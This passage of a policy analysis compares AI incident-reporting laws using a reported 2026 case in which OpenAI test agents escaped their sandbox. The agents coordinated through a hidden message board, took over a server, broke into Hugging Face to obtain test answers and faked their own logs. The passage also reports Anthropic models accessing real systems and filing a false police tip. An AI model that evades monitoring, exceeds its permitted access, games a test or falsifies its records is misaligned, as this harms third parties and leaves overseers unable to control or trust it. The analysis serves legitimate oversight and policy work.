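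| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

When the 72-hour period starts matters more than how long it is. In both New York and Illinois, it can start when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. In the edited-log example, the security team probably had those facts on March 10, so the report would be due on March 13, more than three weeks before the safety committee met. New York's law also mentions 72 hours from a "determination," and a developer might claim it can use the later date. The sensible reading is that the period starts at whichever comes first. This question doesn't arise in Illinois, because its law doesn't mention a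 determination.

New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should help pay for people to read the reports. New York's office can also write regulations, including requirements for more information after an incident. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to which developers and models the law covers, and the legislature would have to adopt them. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) indicates that New York's amended act does not protect whistleblowers.

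Illinois added independent audits, which no other state requires. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Every year an outside auditor will check whether a large developer has complied with the section of the law that covers the framework and the internal-use summaries. The auditor will see unredacted documents, so it may notice if a summary omits the 12 trials in which a model disabled its monitor. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so auditors do not have to check whether a developer has reported every incident it should have. They could still find an unreported incident while checking how the developer follows its own procedures for identifying incidents.

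### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). Developers of these models must track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay."

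A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One serious injury is enough, even if the model did not escape anyone's control or help with a weapon. The definition is therefore much broader than California's, but it still requires harm.

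The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets more exact deadlines. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that has signed it should send a first report within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved:

| Serious incident | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
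| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer should then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the code, a developer would have five days to report that a spy had copied its model's weights, even if no one had been injured. The code also asks developers to send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release it, which would give the office some of the hazard evidence that Kolt and colleagues wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

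Developers have had to comply with these parts of the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone yet for failing to report an incident.

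### Why the triggers stayed narrow

Supporters of SB 53 narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns," according to the Assembly committee. Among other changes, they limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also made risk assessments of internal use confidential instead of public. The amended bill is dated September 5, 2025. The committee heard it six days later and noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

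Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still wanted more changes. They argued that a developer might not know all the facts within 15 days, that $1 million was too much for a paperwork error, and that companies should have 60 days to correct a violation. The deadline objection was weak, because the law requires only a few basic facts and lets developers amend their reports. Their security objection was stronger, because a state office that collects summaries of unreleased models' weaknesses is an attractive target for spies. The groups also doubted that the office needed new summaries every three months.

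They also argued that the law should depend on how dangerous a model is, not on how much money its developer makes, and cited DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that had built a powerful model. The governor's experts had also warned against revenue thresholds. Brookings reports a related criticism, that companies might stay just below the limits on computing power or revenue to avoid the law. Anthropic supported the bill and thought it right to spare smaller companies. It argued that without a law, competition might lead developers to cut back their voluntary disclosures.

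Critics on the other side thought the industry had too much influence. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how New York "quietly stripped" an audit requirement from the RAISE Act after months of negotiations in which companies played a large part.

There was also a reasonable case for narrow triggers. SB 1047 would have covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user," which models that work on their own do constantly, for example when they fix a second bug that nobody mentioned. Only the requirement of a demonstrably increased risk would have excluded such events, and cautious developers might have reported many of them anyway, as chemical companies did in 1978. "Loss of control" is nearly as vague, so requiring an injury at least makes it clear when a developer must report.

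This argument does not apply to stolen weights. A theft is about as easy to define as a car crash, and with so few developers, there would not be many thefts to report. The states could have required a report of every confirmed theft without creating much paperwork. The FRONTIER Act, a bill since proposed in Congress, would require this, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

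## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 and the older triggers

SB 53 had been in force for six months when models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face detected the breach itself and announced it on July 16, 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by AI agents, which are models that carry out long series of actions on their own. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face told law enforcement, but it did not know whose models they were.

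On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. The company had been measuring how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that should have had no open internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face because it might have the answers to the test. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

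### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave dates for what had happened earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents on an internal server |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices this and the messages |
| June 26 | Agents gain an administrator's control over the server |
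| July 4–5 | The agents' activity brings the server down, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, but agents get back onto the internet and start leaving messages again |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them with the break-in |

OpenAI therefore had a warning roughly six weeks before the break-in. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board, which the other team had seen in May. They repaired the server, wiped the messages without realizing what they were, and let the tests resume. Like GM with its ignition switch, OpenAI had the relevant facts in different parts of the company. It accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

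OpenAI also had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company later found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Why the state thought no report was due

On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In July, Arnold and Llerena had gone through the law's conditions one by one and thought it was unclear whether the law required a report.

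Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The break-in injured nobody, so none of those three applies, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. The only remaining trigger covers a model that deceives its developer.

The trigger requires that the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. They had bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every means available, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evidence of deception got stronger on August 26, when two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported after an outside inquiry that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. METR (2026) refers to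 the agents' research into altering their transcripts and to a method that worked. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring and not the company's staff.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. They argue that it doesn't apply because the test was designed to elicit hacking of an assigned target, not deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words "this behavior" better. The exception also can't cover the notes that agents left in May, since those agents were in training.

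The last condition, that the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that a break-in with no injuries and limited financial loss falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little. But OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions no human directed. A company that has said this publicly would have trouble persuading a regulator that the event demonstrated nothing about catastrophic risk.

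By the end of August there was a reasonable argument that OpenAI had a duty to report to the state. Snow testified 16 days before the findings about the logs came out, and his answer now looks too confident.

If SB 53 did apply, and the 15 days started on July 20, the report was due on August 4. It would have added little, because OpenAI had already published more than the law requires. Arnold and Llerena list details that such a report could leave out, including how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. OpenAI voluntarily answered the last question in August.

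Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. It probably would have, since the incidents it listed included models acting on their own in ways no user had requested. But OpenAI would still have had to accept that the incident increased the risk of a critical harm.

### What came out later, and how

More incidents emerged over the next four months. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. According to SecurityWeek, the review missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August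 while gathering material for METR. They showed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January, a fourth case that had been in the company's records for about seven months.

Meta disclosed unauthorized access by its own agents around the same time as Anthropic did. Mission Local reports that Reuters then linked OpenAI to a May incident in which agents hijacked a German website. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident.

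On October 9, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*). In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable," according to Fortune.

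The public therefore learned of these incidents from a victim, journalists and the companies themselves. Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the state learned of any of the incidents before the public did. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that heard Snow's testimony, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in had limits too. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days. They could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and Mission Local reports that they agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. According to a METR statement reproduced by beSpacific (2026), OpenAI's own investigation and earlier incidents in training were also out of scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, though METR wrote that, except where noted,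 OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions.

The researchers learned a good deal about how the agents behaved, including that about 1,200 found the message board and about 700 joined the attack. But the inquiry could not establish what OpenAI's staff knew in May or what they did about it. This is the most important question for a reporting duty, and so far only OpenAI has answered it publicly.

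### The state's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August. In late September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 16 he sued the company for unfair competition and public nuisance.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI had ignored obvious signs that its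 agents had escaped.

No court has ruled on these charges. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organizations affected. It complained that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified, and it promised to keep working with the attorney general.

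The suit seeks $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 alleged losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, but the court could count violations differently. If the allegation is right, the state learned about the 80 losses of control only after a victim's announcement gave it a reason to ask.

### The same facts under the older rules

None of the older reporting rules covers AI models. To compare them with SB 53, we assume that the model is the product and that breaking into a stranger's computers counts as serious harm. OpenAI has not said which day in late May its team noticed the agents' behavior, so we assume it was Friday, May 29. The table shows when a report would have been due, based first on what the team saw in May and then on what OpenAI knew on July 20.

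| Rule | From the signs in May | From the break-in | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report | No report, according to the state; otherwise August 4 | The developer's |
| Chemicals, section 8(e) | Probably June 28 | August 19 | The company's, based on what any employee able to understand the evidence knew |
| Car defect notice | No report | July 28, if the July 21 announcement counts as a defect determination | The company's alone |
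| Early-warning data | A count, by July 30 | A count, by October 30 | Nobody's |
| Device malfunction report | Probably June 28 | August 19 at the latest | The company's, but any employee's knowledge starts the clock |
| Consumer products, section 15(b) | Probably June 23 | July 21 | The company's, based on what a careful firm would have learned |

Three of the five older rules would probably have required a report before the agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11.

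It is debatable whether section 8(e) would have required a report. In May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when the agents should have been able to do neither, but the staff knew of no harm to outsiders. OpenAI could have replied that models often cheat on their tasks, which its August account traces back a decade, and that section 8(e) exempts findings that merely confirm a well-established effect. But EPA's 1991 guide requires a report when a known effect appears at a lower dose than before, and cheating by getting past the company's own security is at least as important a change as a lower dose.

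EPA also expects companies to combine weak evidence. By July 5, OpenAI's staff also knew about the outage and about a way for users of the server to gain extra powers. If the evidence became sufficient only then, the report would have been due on August 4.

Of the older triggers, the car rule would have let OpenAI stay silent the longest, because a carmaker's duty to report starts when it determines that its product has a defect. OpenAI could have blamed the design of the test or the server's software, which another company made, and never concluded that its model had a defect. GM put off its own defect determination for 16 months.

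Early-warning data would have required OpenAI to count events, such as its agents reaching the internet without permission, but not to decide what those events meant. But the count for April to June would have been due on July 30, after the break-in. If developers filed monthly, as NHTSA proposed for carmakers in 2023, and still had 30 days to file, the May count would have been due on June 30.

A company can only count what it records, and OpenAI was not running its monitors on these tests. AI companies can fix this more easily than carmakers could. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action and alerts a person. Such a program could produce the counts at almost no extra cost.

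The device rule covers malfunctions that would be likely to cause serious harm if they happened again. In May, an engineer at OpenAI might reasonably have doubted that the malfunction met this test. But it happened again in July, and the agents used their internet access to attack another company.

Under the consumer-product rule, OpenAI would have had until June 5 to get the news to the person responsible for reporting. It would then have had ten working days to investigate, ending on June 22 because of the June 19 holiday, and the report would have been due the next day. The word "could" in the trigger makes a report more likely, because OpenAI would not have had to conclude that its agents would harm anyone. Once it had traced the break-in on July 20, it would have had 24 hours to report it, so its announcement on July 21 was about as fast as this rule requires.

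These results depend heavily on treating a break-in as serious harm. The device and consumer rules cover death and injury, and section 8(e) covers injury to health or the environment. If only physical harm counted, OpenAI probably would not have had to report under any of the three. Copying an old law word for word would therefore not have solved California's problem. The older rules do offer a way to require a report because of what a finding could lead to, while three of SB 53's four triggers depend on harm that has already happened.

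A report on June 28 would have given an agency 13 days to stop the attack, but few agencies that receive such reports work that fast. The report would probably have done more good inside OpenAI, because filing it would have required the team that noticed the agents in May to tell whoever was responsible for reporting. The people who handled the July outage would then have been more likely to know that agents had already been on the internet, and might not have restarted the tests so soon.

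### How far the comparison holds

There is no agreed scale for how serious an AI model's escape is, as there is for a chemical's toxicity (LD50). The usual measures of exposure are also little help, since the research model had no customers yet reached another company's servers. A developer could reasonably complain that it can't weigh severity against probability without a way to measure either.

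But EPA did not have its LD50 cutoffs in 1978 either. It worked them out in the 1990s, after companies had sent it many notices, and it had always required reports of the gravest effects regardless of exposure. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that SB 53 requires a developer to know how an incident affects the risk before reporting it, although the purpose of reporting is to find this out. Some events can also be reported without a scale, because it is usually clear whether a model got into somebody else's system without permission. There are borderline cases. OpenAI's agents, for example, also used public code-sharing and screenshot websites without breaking into them.

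Models also change much faster than chemicals. A rat study from 1981 still describes the same molecule today, but OpenAI took its research model out of use soon after the incident, so a report that arrived a month later would have described a model nobody was using. This is a good reason for short deadlines, and NHTSA made a similar adjustment for cars that get frequent software updates. But it is a weak reason to drop reporting altogether, because a warning about one model is likely to be useful to people testing the next. Two different OpenAI models took part in the attack, and Anthropic found similar behavior in models it had tested months apart.

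The most serious difference is that a report may itself be dangerous. An account of how agents escaped could help a criminal or another model do the same, whereas a study of malformed rat pups does not help anyone harm a fetus. The risk is plausible because some of OpenAI's agents, once online, read the published paper and code for the test they were taking and used them to work out how it might score their answers.

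However, a first report does not have to include the method. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice at once and the details later if fast reporting would interfere with fixing the problem. OpenAI voluntarily did something similar when it announced the incident on July 21, told the software's maker about the flaw, and published its full technical report in August. To avoid repeating the FDA's mistake with surgical staplers, the state could publish the company's name and the type of event and keep only the method secret.

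### Proposals to widen the duty

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results. They would also require reports of whatever is most likely to change what governments and the public believe about the risks, such as unexpected behavior, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. An agency could refine the list by regulation and investigate when a report gives too little information. They want states to pass reports on to federal officials and, where appropriate, to companies with the same weakness. They criticize state laws that restrict the sharing of internal-use assessments.

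The proposal's general standard would have covered what OpenAI saw in May. It could also cause disputes like the one EPA had with chemical companies over "substantial risk," because a developer can always say that a finding did not surprise it. The power to write regulations is therefore an important part of the proposal.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, is more cautious. It describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The report concludes that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it includes how incoming reports are sorted among the choices that will shape the law for years. But the law can't produce much evidence if it doesn't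 cover the largest known incident of its first year.

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on August 21, 18 days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose such attacks. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass" an outside party's security and expose its confidential information.

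Required monitoring would address a real weakness, because a developer that does not look for problems has none to report. The word "could" also improves on a trigger that requires an injury. But the definition is narrow. It covers the attack on Hugging Face but not the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own servers, and it would not clearly cover the message board in May. It would also exclude the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the model did not need to get past any security to send it.

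OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the change. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the cost could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he added that the protections might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53's frontier threshold currently exempts most small companies, so this objection matters mainly if the state extends the duty to them.

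In September, Governor Newsom ordered a review of California's AI safety laws. *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026) cites agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security. The review's recommendations, released on November 18, would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, and require independent testing from training through deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

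These are only recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

A spokesperson for Cal OES, which would have to read any additional reports, told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." The concern about excessive reporting is fair, because AI companies also have stolen laptops and phishing emails, and the FDA's experience with cancer trials shows how a vague duty can bury useful reports. The law could exclude routine incidents by covering only events in which a model enters an outside system without permission, escapes a sealed test or falsifies its own logs.

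Cal OES could probably handle the number of reports. Brookings estimates that SB 53 covers at most about eight companies. If each had 80 such events a year, the number that California alleges for OpenAI over an unspecified period, the state would receive 640 reports. EPA receives about 550 notices of substantial risk a year and processes them with roughly the equivalent of two full-time employees. A report on an escaped model would take longer to read than a rat study, but even if each report took ten times as much work, Cal OES would need only about two dozen people.
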